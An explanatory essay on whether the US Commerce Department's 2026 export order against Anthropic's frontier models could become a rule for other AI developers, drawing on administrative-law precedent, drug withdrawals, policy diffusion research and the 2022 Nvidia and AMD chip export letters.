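# Whether emergency measures against one AI developer become rules for others

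## What an ad hoc measure is and how it can set a precedent

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to cut off every foreign national from two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. The order applied to no other developer, which raises the question of whether a restriction that a government presents as exceptional remains limited to one company or becomes the way governments treat other developers.

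Authorities in the United States and Europe have restricted the products of individual AI companies several times since 2022, on grounds ranging from data protection to national security. Much of the recent debate is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies make them, and a restriction on one changes what the others can expect.

An *ad hoc measure* is a restriction that an authority imposes on one named developer or product without a general rule that already required it. The authority usually has some legal power to act, but it has not announced beforehand which facts will trigger the restriction. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, described this gap for frontier models, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluates before release without a published standard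 that links its findings to any particular restriction.

A fine differs from an ad hoc measure because it punishes a company for breaking a rule that already bound everyone in its position. A general rule differs because it covers every company that fits a description, including companies that do not exist yet. A developer's decision to hold back its own product is not an ad hoc measure either, because no authority imposed it. Anthropic made such a decision with Mythos, which it first released only to a group of key partners, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Government requests are harder to classify. A company can in principle refuse one, but may not feel very free to if it has just watched a rival receive an order.

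### Three meanings of "precedent"

Commentators often say that an order like the one against Anthropic "sets a precedent", but lawyers, regulators and politicians mean different things by "precedent".

In the strict sense, a precedent is a court ruling that later courts must follow or at least consider. The facts of the two cases can be quite different. In *American Whitewater v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2026), a dispute about a Missouri dam, the D.C. Circuit relied on a sentence from its decision in *Westar Energy, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2007), a case about electricity fees. An ad hoc measure produces this kind of precedent only if somebody sues and a court reaches a decision, which may either narrow or confirm the authority's power. Short measures often end before a court rules, and federal courts generally drop a case once the dispute is no longer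 live. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable and Mythos after eighteen days.

An agency's past decision can also be a precedent for that agency. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Its *Precedential Decision Making in Agency Adjudication* (2022) calls a decision precedential when the agency's adjudicators must follow its holding unless they can distinguish the earlier case. ACUS notes that some agencies give this status to all their appellate decisions and others only to some. Beyond this formal rule, agencies have a looser and more general duty to treat like cases alike or explain the difference.

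A political precedent makes a step easier to repeat, though it obliges nobody to repeat it. Officials now have a text to copy, they know the company complied, and the public has seen it happen once. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* used "precedent" in roughly this sense when it claimed that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. That claim overstates the law, since the order bound one company for less than three weeks, but it could still turn out to be right as a forecast of how officials will behave. Hoefer described the mechanism more carefully: individual enforcement decisions accumulate until together they work like a rule, and a framework can exist before anyone has designed one.

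### Why an agency may start with a single case

US law gives agencies a good deal of room to act against one company first and write the rule later, or never. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1947 decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was reviewing plans to reorganise a utility holding company, the company's managers bought preferred stock that would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock. No rule forbade the purchases and nobody alleged fraud, but the SEC refused to let the managers convert their shares and made them surrender the stock at cost plus accumulated dividends.

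The managers won the first case in 1943, because the SEC had relied on principles from earlier court decisions that did not support its order. The SEC then reached the same result on a new ground, its own experience of how managers can exploit a reorganisation, and this time the Supreme Court upheld it. The majority gave three reasons why an agency must be able to act without a general rule. The agency may face a problem it could not reasonably have foreseen, it may have too little experience to turn a tentative judgement into a rule, or the problem may vary so much from case to case that no general rule could cover it. The majority concluded that the choice between rule and individual order "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency".

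*Chenery* matters here because all three reasons fit frontier AI rather well. But the judgment also sets limits that people tend to forget. Agencies should fill gaps in a statute through rules "as much as possible", and an agency that proceeds by individual order must state its grounds clearly enough for a court to judge them. The court may not supply a better reason for the agency.

The decision has had critics from the start. In a December 1946 note (SEC Historical Society, 1946), Justice Felix Frankfurter accepted that a decision-maker may depart from a general rule in suitable circumstances, but objected to deciding a case "without any reference to any general considerations". Lawson and Postell (2023), in *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"*, note that only four justices signed the opinion, while one agreed with the result without giving reasons, two dissented and two took no part. They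 argue that an agency threatens due process when it creates a new standard and applies it to someone's property at the same time, and that courts should presume against that power. They concede that a litigant making their full constitutional argument today would almost certainly lose. For now, a regulator has solid legal support for starting with a single company, as long as its statute allows individual orders.

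### What the first case obliges the agency to do next

Once an agency has acted, it is less free to act differently later. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency can fail that test by acting inconsistently without explaining why.

In the 2007 electricity case, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had made an exception for one company and refused it to another. The commission charges utilities an annual fee based on the power they transmit, and gave them until 31 December 2002 to correct their figures for 2001. Kansas City Power and Light sent its correction in March 2003, and the commission accepted it. Westar, another utility, found similar errors in its own figures and filed a correction in December 2003, but the commission refused it. The commission said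 its own auditors had delayed Kansas City Power and Light. The D.C. Circuit found no evidence for that and sent the matter back, requiring the commission either to make the same exception for Westar or to point to a relevant difference.

A real difference between two cases is enough to justify treating them differently. In a later case, the D.C. Circuit (2022) reviewed the commission's refusal to let a Colorado utility use a fast-track process for connecting new power plants to its grid. The commission had approved virtually identical requests from other grid operators, but the judges accepted its explanation that those operators owned no power plants, while the Colorado company did and might favour its own.

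Judges disagree about how alike two cases must be. In the Missouri case, the commission had refused to let a river conservation group join a proceeding late because the group had no good excuse for the delay. Yet it had admitted others without asking for an excuse, including some who were more than a year late. Judge Pan, dissenting in part, thought such decisions depended so heavily on their facts that the earlier ones could be distinguished from this one. The majority of the D.C. Circuit replied that every case has its own facts, so an agency could always find some detail to justify unequal treatment afterward. The majority was concerned less with the result in any one case than with the commission's use of different legal tests for similar applicants.

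European Union law has a similar principle. The European Court of Justice requires that comparable situations "must not be treated differently" and also that different situations must not be treated the same, unless there is an objective justification. The principle binds the legislature as well as regulators. In *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre* (2008), a French court asked whether the EU could include steel plants in its emissions trading scheme while leaving out the chemical and non-ferrous metal sectors. The European Court of Justice held that it could, because the difference in treatment might be regarded as justified.

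The duty is weaker for AI than it first looks. An authority that has suspended one model and ignored a comparable one can correct the unequal treatment by suspending the second, releasing the first, or explaining why they differ. Only suspending the second spreads the measure. The duty is largely missing from American export controls. A provision in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title exempts functions under the export control statute of 2018, with narrow exceptions, from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on judicial review. A developer that receives an export order therefore can't bring the ordinary claim that the government spared a similar rival. The same provision removes the usual requirement of public notice and comment before a new rule, so the Commerce Department can turn a single order into a general rule unusually fast.

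It is also unclear when two AI models count as alike. Hoefer distinguishes two theories of control. If a model is restricted because it has a dangerous capability, every model with that capability is a like case. If it is restricted because it *adds* danger beyond what is already available, the first such model is a special case and later ones may not qualify. Anthropic took the second view, arguing that other public models could find the same software flaws. It also warned that the government's apparent standard would halt nearly all new frontier releases if officials applied it to everyone. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome and was interpreting an unpublished letter, but its argument does show that rivals cannot work out whether they will be restricted next unless the government publishes its reasons.

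### What can follow a first measure

*Replication* is the later use of the same kind of measure against another developer, by the same authority or a different one. *Codification* is turning a measure against one developer into a general rule or law. A regulator can do both, for example by suspending another developer's product while it drafts a general rule.

*Anticipatory compliance* is a change that other developers make without being asked, because they expect the same treatment, and it is much harder to observe. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish their users' nationality. Such advice shows that pressure existed, but not that any developer changed anything, and a developer that did might have had its own commercial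 reasons.

A *one-off* is a measure that nobody replicated or codified in the period examined. The label is provisional, since a regulator can return to an old measure years later. A one-off can also have considerable influence. If every rival quietly adopts the safeguard the authority wanted, the authority has no reason to act again, so a very effective measure looks isolated.

### Why a second measure does not prove a precedent effect

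Suppose a regulator suspends one model in March and another in May. Both suspensions may have a *common cause*, a shared fact such as equal capability that would have led the regulator to suspend the second model even if it had never suspended the first. The sequence alone therefore doesn't show that the March order led to the May order.

In an invented example, two developers, Alder and Birch, release 200 pairs of equally capable models. Each pair has one model from each developer, released a month apart. In 100 pairs both models are dangerously good at hacking, and in the other 100 neither is. The regulator judges each model separately, without regard to its earlier decisions. It suspends a dangerous model 80% of the time and a harmless one, by mistake, 10% of the time.

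Among the dangerous pairs, the regulator suspends Alder 80 times, and in 64 of those cases it also suspends Birch. Among the harmless pairs, it suspends Alder 10 times, and in one of those cases it also suspends Birch. The regulator therefore suspends Birch in 65 of the 90 cases where it suspends Alder (72%), but in only 25 of the 110 where it does not (23%). By construction, Alder's suspension has no influence on Birch's, yet it appears to triple Birch's risk. This apparent effect disappears when the comparison covers only dangerous models, because Birch then has an 80% chance of suspension whether or not Alder is suspended.

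A more timid regulator might suspend a dangerous Birch model 80% of the time if it has already acted against Alder, but only 20% of the time if it has not. The first order then quadruples the chance that Birch is suspended. But an observer who sees one dangerous pair, with Alder already suspended, would expect Birch's suspension with the same 80% probability under either regulator. The regulators differ in how likely they would have been to suspend Birch without the first order, which nobody can observe.

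The evidence that one measure set a precedent for another has to be indirect, and some kinds are stronger than others. Officials may cite the first case when they justify the second. This is some evidence, especially in internal papers written before the decision, but officials also cite earlier cases to make a choice they have already made look consistent. Reused wording by itself shows only that the drafters saved time by copying the first order. It is stronger evidence when a different authority copies the text, or when the copy keeps details that make no sense for the second product.

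Timing helps distinguish the two explanations if they predict different dates. A regulator that responds to capability should act soon after a worrying test result or a release. If a regulator instead acts soon after the first order, against a product that has been on the market unchanged for a year, the first order probably influenced its decision. Dates are very weak evidence when developers release similar models within weeks of each other, as they now do.

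How the authority treats comparable rivals is probably the best evidence available. If it does not restrict an equally capable model, capability alone cannot explain the measures it took. If it restricts a weaker model after the first order, but had tolerated models of that strength before, the order is much more likely to have set a precedent. This test requires an agreed way to compare capability, which the parties to a dispute will seldom provide.

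The weeks after the Anthropic order already show the ambiguity. The White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold reports that the reason was the model's advanced capabilities, as one would expect if capability had caused both steps. But OpenAI said that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", which suggests that it feared a political precedent.

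## What research on other fields says about exceptional measures spreading

Governments have restricted too few AI developers for anyone to calculate how often such measures spread. The record is much longer for medicines, where regulators and manufacturers have withdrawn hundreds of approved drugs since the 1950s. Those withdrawals give a rough base rate, a first estimate of how common an outcome is before considering the details of a case.

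### How often drug withdrawals spread

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examines drugs that left the market because of suspected harm to patients. The researchers searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, reference books and medical databases. They found 644 withdrawn products and excluded 182, mostly herbal and over-the-counter products and drugs that companies had dropped for commercial reasons. Nearly all the remaining 462 first left the market between 1953 and 2013.

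Of the 462 products, 179 (39%) were withdrawn in a single country, 240 (52%) in two or more countries but not everywhere, and only 43 (9.3%) worldwide. About three in five were therefore withdrawn in more than one country.

These percentages don't apply directly to AI. The review counts withdrawals by manufacturers as well as by regulators, so a company pulling its own drug from twenty countries is counted the same way as twenty regulators following one another. Some drugs may never have been sold in the countries counted as not withdrawing them. The review also tracks whether withdrawals of one product spread across countries, not whether they spread to rival products, so the closest AI equivalent is several countries blocking the same chatbot.

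The review found that in 71% of cases, the best evidence before the withdrawal was case reports, which describe individual patients and can't establish that the drug caused the harm. The share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although that last group included only 26 drugs. Regulators could reasonably disagree over evidence this weak. Onakpoya and colleagues put more weight on poor coordination and differences in regulators' capacity, since withdrawals per country were significantly rarer in Africa than on any other continent.

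*Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a review of weight-loss drugs, is more relevant to whether measures spread between rivals. It cites an earlier finding that most anti-obesity treatments have left the market because of adverse reactions, with heart and psychiatric problems recurring among the newer ones. These drugs compete for the same patients and tend to harm them in similar ways. Action against one drug could have led to action against others, but the same pattern could have arisen if each drug was withdrawn separately because it damaged the heart.

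### Why officials copy other officials

Political scientists have spent decades trying to separate real copying from this kind of coincidence. They call the spread of a policy from one government to another *policy diffusion*. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguished four ways in which it happens:

- *Learning*: officials see that a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it for that reason.
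- *Economic competition*: officials consider what they would lose to, or gain from, their neighbours by adopting it.
- *Imitation*: officials copy a government they want to resemble, without asking whether the policy worked.
- *Coercion*: another government, usually a higher one, pushes them towards a policy or forbids it.

They tested all four on anti-smoking laws in the 675 US cities with at least 50,000 people, from 1975 to 2000. The laws restricted smoking in government buildings, restricted it in restaurants or made it harder for young people to buy cigarettes. The researchers estimated the odds that each city would adopt its first law of each type in a given year. They controlled for features that might lead similar cities to act alike anyway, including income, education and the state's smoking rate.

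The researchers couldn't observe any of the mechanisms directly, so they used a proxy for each. For learning, they used the share of the state's population already living under a local law of the same type. For competition, they added up the population of nearby cities without the law and divided it by the city's own population. A small town next to a city five times its size scores 5.0 and the city scores 0.2, reflecting that the town's restaurants have far more customers to lose. For imitation, they checked whether the nearest larger city in the state had already acted. For coercion, they checked whether the state had passed its own law or barred cities from legislating.

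All four mattered when the researchers tested them separately. A city's odds of adopting a law rose by 49% for every additional ten percentage points of the state's population under a local law. They fell by 33% with a typical (one standard deviation) increase in exposure to competition. A city was three times as likely to act if its nearest larger neighbour had done so. A state law lowered the odds of a local one by 26%, and a state ban on local laws lowered them by 94%. Cities adopted a law on only about 1.5% of the occasions when they could have, so even with the larger increases, most would do nothing in a given year.

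When the researchers put all the mechanisms into one model, the threefold effect of imitation shrank to about 58% higher odds, mainly because much of what had looked like copying a big neighbour was learning from cities across the state. Someone who sees a small regulator follow a large one can easily mistake learning for imitation in the same way. Imitation also faded quickly. When the researchers measured each influence two years earlier, the estimated effect of imitation fell by nearly half, while those of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

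A larger neighbour's law raised the odds of adoption by 59% for a city of 50,000 and by 34% for a city of 500,000, while larger cities responded more strongly to experience elsewhere in the state. If national regulators behave similarly, small ones with few technical staff are likely to copy prominent regulators soon after they act or not at all, and well-staffed ones are likely to wait for results.

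I would trust the ranking of these effects more than their size. The learning measure reflects how much experience was available, but nobody checked whether officials had studied it. A statewide change in attitudes to smoking that the controls missed could produce the same pattern. Anti-smoking laws were general rules that cities seldom repealed, while an order against one AI developer may last only weeks and leave other authorities little to learn from.

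In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, Shipan and Volden (2006) asked whether local laws make a state law more likely, through a snowball effect, or less likely, because they relieve the pressure for one. They found that more professional state legislatures were better at learning from local laws. Similarly, a series of orders against individual AI developers could make a statute more likely or make one seem unnecessary, and the outcome may depend partly on the legislature's capacity.

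### When a threat takes the place of an order

Diffusion research counts laws, but an authority can also change a company's behaviour without adopting a law or rule. It can use warning letters, official speeches or private meetings to signal that it may act unless the company changes course. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defended such threats against a legal literature that mostly treats them as an abuse. He argued that they suit industries "undergoing rapid change", where the technology or business model is new and the facts are unclear, but are much harder to justify in settled industries.

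He argues that an agency that writes a rule early has to base it on poor information, and the rule may last for decades, while an agency that waits gives up any influence as the industry takes shape. A threat lets the agency steer companies in the meantime without committing itself to a rule.

Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, replied that the choice is false, since an agency can open an inquiry, hold workshops or use the emergency procedure for making rules. His deeper objection is about due process, because a company that receives a threat has no formal decision to appeal and no hearing at which to contest the facts, and it may give up something legal. In January 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission warned 78 retailers that clothes labelled as bamboo might be rayon. Brito found no sign in the letter that the commission had evidence against the recipients. Wu considered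 it an advantage of such letters that they can stop a practice before the agency knows the facts.

I think Brito's argument about fairness is stronger, but a three-year inquiry doesn't help much with a product that changes every three months. Two more recent contributions partly reconcile fairness with speed. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), which Lakier (2026) examines in an article on informal government coercion, the US Supreme Court reaffirmed that the First Amendment bars officials from using threats against third parties to suppress speech they dislike. This protects companies only where speech is at stake. In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) proposes making routine communications between regulators and companies more transparent, which he argues would reduce abuse while keeping regulators effective.

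One of Wu's examples also shows how pressure on a single company can become a rule. In 2004 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gave a speech telling internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including the freedom to use any application. The FCC had made no rule requiring this. The next year it investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls, and closed the case when the company signed a settlement and paid $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

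Later in 2005 the FCC turned Powell's freedoms into a policy statement, and in 2008 it enforced the statement against Comcast, a far larger company. Comcast sued and won in 2010, when the D.C. Circuit held that the communications statute gave the FCC no jurisdiction over Comcast's internet service. The FCC adopted similar requirements as a formal rule before the end of that year, and Verizon challenged the rule.

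So a measure against one small firm led to a similar one after three years and a formal rule after five. But Powell had announced the policy before anyone investigated Madison River, so the case may have been the first application of a plan that already covered the whole industry. The Comcast ruling probably did more than the Madison River settlement to bring about the formal rule, because it showed the FCC that it could not go on enforcing a policy statement.

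### Whether emergency powers recede

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known reason to doubt officials when they present an exceptional measure as temporary, as they usually do. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly through the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. In each crisis it raised taxes, spent more and took on new regulatory powers. Much of this expansion ended with the crisis, but the government never shrank back to its earlier size. Higgs called this a *ratchet effect*.

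Higgs added in a later paper, *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, that people inside and outside government exploit each phase of the process to obtain policies they already wanted. An order against one company could plausibly spread this way. For example, an official who has long favoured licensing AI models could use an incident at one developer to demand that all developers get licences.

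The theory is difficult to test. The F. A. Hayek Program at the Mercatus Center stresses that, for Higgs, a crisis alone does not make the expansion permanent, because that also depends on the ideological climate. Unless somebody measures that climate beforehand, any outcome can seem to fit the theory. Higgs also chose three of the largest emergencies in American history, all of which had lasting effects. A fair base rate would include minor emergency measures that were dropped and forgotten.

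Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) examines laws that Congress writes to expire. A permanent law stays in force until a majority repeals it, while a temporary law ends unless a majority votes to keep it. Because passing any law takes so much effort, this default can decide whether a policy survives. Gersen traces the idea to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would force Congress to debate the army again and give opponents a regular chance to alert the public.

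Gersen recommends temporary laws particularly for newly recognised risks, when legislators know little and may overreact. A temporary law lets Congress act at once and decide again when it has better information. His main example is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which committed the federal government for three years to sharing insurers' losses from terrorism. Insurers had begun to refuse terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and nobody could estimate the risk of another attack. Gersen admits that companies may behave differently if they know a law will soon lapse than they would under a permanent one, so Congress can draw the wrong conclusions from the trial.

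Some temporary laws are renewed and others lapse. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks and set about half of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It extended those powers for three months, then renewed most of them in March 2006. But the ban on certain assault weapons that Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit lapsed despite proposals to make it permanent. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* offers one explanation, that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would return if the temporary one expired. Kysar (2011) doubts the wider case for expiry dates and argues that they don't tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility.

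According to *After the sunset*, a temporary law can go on affecting behaviour after it ends, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. In *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013) want governments to use this effect deliberately, treating a temporary law as a nudge. A developer that builds an identity check to satisfy a three-week order might well keep it after the order expires.

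Gersen shows how a measure can end, while Higgs is concerned with the staff, powers and expectations that remain afterwards, so they disagree less than they first seem to. For orders against AI developers, I lean towards Higgs, because Gersen's safeguard depends on a legislature having to vote again. An official who can extend an order alone faces no comparable obstacle, and even after the order is lifted, the power to issue another remains.

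### Six features that may decide whether a measure spreads

These findings suggest six features of a measure that could affect what follows it. Six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways, and far fewer than 64 authorities have acted against AI developers. Comparing cases therefore can't isolate the effect of each feature, though a few cases can still count against a prediction.

When an authority acts on a *ground that rivals share*, such as a dangerous capability or a common way of collecting data, the measure should spread to other developers and eventually be written into general rules, because the same reasons apply to them. A measure based on something peculiar to the firm, such as lying to an inspector, should remain a one-off. What happened with weight-loss drugs fits this prediction, though a common cause would explain it equally well.

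An authority is also more likely to replicate its own measure if it has a *reusable legal power*, one that covers any developer and needs no new legislation. A second order then takes little extra work. But such a power could also delay codification, since an authority that can always issue another order has less reason to write a rule. If the power is weak or disputed, the measure will probably either remain a one-off or, if the authority is determined, lead to a new rule on a firmer legal basis. The FCC wrote such a rule after it lost to Comcast.

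*Published reasons* should help a measure spread to other authorities, which can check the evidence and adapt the argument to their own law. They should also make codification more likely, because the drafters of a general rule can start from the published text. If an authority keeps its reasons secret, others can imitate the order but can't learn much from it. The anti-smoking study suggests that any copying should then come quickly and fade, whereas copying of a published decision could continue for years. The effect on anticipatory compliance is harder to predict, because rivals can learn from published reasons exactly what to change, but secrecy might lead cautious developers to change more than the authority wanted.

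Gersen's work implies that a stated end condition should make a measure more likely to remain a one-off, at least if somebody must make a fresh decision to continue it. A fixed date gives rivals a reason to wait, whereas they can use a list of required changes to avoid the same treatment. With a list, more rivals should therefore comply in advance, and fewer further orders should follow. If Higgs is right, the end condition will make little difference to later measures, because the authority keeps the power and has learned how to use it.

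*Drawbacks for the issuing authority* should make emergency measures less likely to spread. An order may deprive the government of a tool its own staff use, anger the public, provoke a lawsuit or drive investment abroad. In the anti-smoking study, small cities held back while their neighbours had no such law, but for two adjoining cities of equal size this reluctance disappeared once each had about 147,000 people. By analogy, authorities in large markets should be less easily deterred, and the drawbacks for everyone else should shrink as more of them act. Serious drawbacks could also change the form of the next measure. An authority that found a formal order painful may try a request or a threat instead, and an observer who looked only for orders would then count the first one as a one-off.

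Replication becomes more likely as the *number of authorities able to act* grows. If each authority has a 10% chance of acting against a rival and they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 10% with one authority, 65% with ten and 96% with thirty. Regulators watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, and the drug record suggests that many of them may act against the same product. A higher government can also end the process by forbidding lower ones to act, though announcing the ban in advance may prompt more of them to act before it takes effect. When North Carolina decided to bar local smoking rules, it gave localities three months to adopt their own first. Shipan and Volden cite 89 new local rules in that window, compared with 16 in all the years before.

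## The export letters to Nvidia and AMD that became general chip rules

In August 2022 the US Commerce Department told two American chip designers, Nvidia and AMD, that they now needed a licence to sell their most powerful AI chips to China. No general rule required one at the time. Six weeks later the department published a rule that put the same restriction on every company.

Nvidia and AMD mostly supply AI developers, and a developer that cannot buy fast chips will struggle to train a frontier model. The Commerce Department restricted both companies with "is informed" letters, which it also used against Anthropic in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

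### How an "is informed" letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, publishes a list of goods that need a licence for particular destinations. Companies can usually ship other goods freely, unless they know that the buyer will use them for a forbidden purpose. BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* covers military uses. Its general prohibition on exports to China applies only when the exporter knows that certain items will go to the armed forces or to someone who supports them.

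The "is informed" clause removes that defence. BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of *any* item because there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will end up in military use. This is a low bar, because the clause doesn't specify how large the risk must be, and BIS doesn't have to prove that a customer has misused the product or show the company its evidence. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give the notice, which can be oral as long as BIS confirms it in writing within two working days. Commerce has a similar power over activities that may help develop weapons of mass destruction, as Just Security notes.

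According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024), each letter specifies what now needs a licence, how BIS will judge applications and how the company should apply. A recipient that ships without a licence faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as any company that breaks a licence requirement.

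A letter can take effect at once because BIS doesn't have to change the regulations, which already require a company to get a licence once BIS tells it to. General export rules are also exempt from public comment, but BIS has to draft and publish them, and the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) requires the president to notify two congressional committees before any amendment to the export regulations. That duty doesn't seem to apply to a letter, since it doesn't amend them.

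A letter binds only its recipient because the duty comes from the notice, and BIS has not notified the company's competitors. As a result, trade lawyer Nancy Fischer said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), a company may lose its Chinese customers while a rival goes on selling them a similar product. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has also objected to the letters.

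### The letters of August 2022

The government told Nvidia on 26 August that it needed a licence, "effective immediately", to export certain products to China, Hong Kong and Russia. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* quotes Nvidia's description of the requirement in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The requirement covered the A100, then widely used to train AI models, the forthcoming H100, and any system that contained either chip.

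SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that the letter also required Nvidia to get a licence for any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Without that provision, Nvidia could have sold a near-copy of the A100 under another name.

AMD received its own notice, which it said affected its MI250 chip. The public learned of both restrictions from the companies, which disclosed them late on 31 August (Fortune, 2022). The government's stated reason also comes from Nvidia's account. ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* quotes that reason as a risk that China might divert the chips to a "military end use" or "military end user", which closely follows the wording of the regulation.

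Nvidia had forecast revenue of $5.9 billion for the quarter and said that about $400 million of it, or 7%, might fall under the restriction. AMD did not expect a material effect. We can learn little from the two letters about whether one restriction led to the other, because they came so close together and covered such similar chips. The chips' performance is an obvious common cause of both restrictions.

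### What the October rule added

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October. Its chip controls took effect two weeks later and apply to any chip that meets two thresholds.

The first threshold is a data rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips, not counting most memory chips. This matters for AI because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The second threshold is a score of at least 4,800 for the speed and precision of the chip's arithmetic. BIS calculates the score by multiplying the maximum number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800.

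Nvidia advertised the A100 at 312 trillion such operations, a score of 4,992, and a data rate of 600 gigabytes a second. The chip exceeds the arithmetic threshold by 4% and exactly meets the data-rate threshold. BIS had in effect turned the description in Nvidia's letter, "roughly as good as an A100", into numbers that any manufacturer could check against its own products.

The rule went well beyond the letters in other ways:

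- It covered computers that contain the chips, and chips made abroad with certain American software or technology.
- It restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers, which it defined by their computing power and physical size.
- It added controls on chipmaking equipment, so that China could not simply produce the missing chips itself.

BIS would by default refuse most licence applications, and it expected the new chip controls to generate about 1,600 more applications a year. The rule exempted *deemed exports* from the new chip licence requirement. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. The new chip control was aimed at China, while Russia came under separate controls.

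This time BIS published its reasons, arguing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, design weapons (including nuclear ones) and monitor its own citizens. It invited comments until 12 December, although the controls took effect weeks earlier. It also gave companies some time to adjust. Goods already on their way to China on 7 October could still arrive under the old terms if the export was complete within a month, and a temporary licence protected some supply chains that ran through China to customers elsewhere.

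### Were the letters a stopgap?

The general rules were probably already planned when the letters went out. On 12 September, 17 days after Nvidia received its notice, Freifeld and Alper (2022) reported in *Biden to hit China with broader curbs* that the Commerce Department planned to publish rules the following month codifying the letters to Nvidia and AMD. The rules would also cover restrictions that the department had imposed by letter earlier that year on three makers of chipmaking equipment, KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials. A senior Commerce official told Freifeld and Alper that the department generally tries to turn the restrictions in such letters into regulations.

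Officials are unlikely to have started from nothing in late August and had a plan for such a complicated rule by mid-September. Fischer, too, described the letters as an attempt to "get ahead of" regulation. But the evidence is circumstantial, and Freifeld and Alper's sources warned that the restrictions might still change, so the rule's text was apparently not final when the letters went out.

If officials had already decided to keep this class of chip from China, the letters and the later rule were both steps in that policy, and the letters were not a precedent that led to the rule. The letters may still have influenced the rule's details, since its thresholds match the A100 so closely, but officials could equally have chosen the A100 beforehand as the benchmark for both.

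The policy also needed a general rule to work. A Chinese buyer that could no longer get an A100 would look for the nearest substitute. Freifeld and Alper named Intel and the start-up Cerebras as companies pursuing the same market. Foreign suppliers posed a similar problem. Clete Willems, a former trade official in the first Trump administration, told the reporters that broad regulations "that others can replicate" were better for coordinating with allies. An allied government can adapt a published threshold to its own law much more easily than a private letter to an American company.

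### The H20 letter and its reversal

Nvidia designed around the thresholds by cutting the A100's data rate to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the new version to China as the A800. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-rate test, which brought the A800 under the controls. Nvidia then produced the H20, which performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score of 2,368 was less than half the original threshold and just below 2,400, a lower limit that the 2023 rule had introduced for some less powerful chips. Yet the H20's fast memory made it good at running trained models.

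Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 to China without a licence, and some American companies wanted that to change. In March 2025 Anthropic urged the White House to strengthen controls on computing hardware and named the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for other chips with similar memory or data-transfer speeds. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's request influenced the decision.

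This time, Nvidia reported, the stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That wording matches a power BIS gave itself in the October 2022 rule, through a new "is informed" clause for supercomputers. The rule that codified the first letters thus also gave BIS a basis for later ones, which could restrict chips that its general thresholds allowed.

The H20 letter cost Nvidia far more than the 2022 letter. The company had made the chip mainly for China and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock it could not sell and supplies it had agreed to buy. AMD faced a matching licence requirement for its MI308, another chip adapted for China, and warned of charges of up to $800 million.

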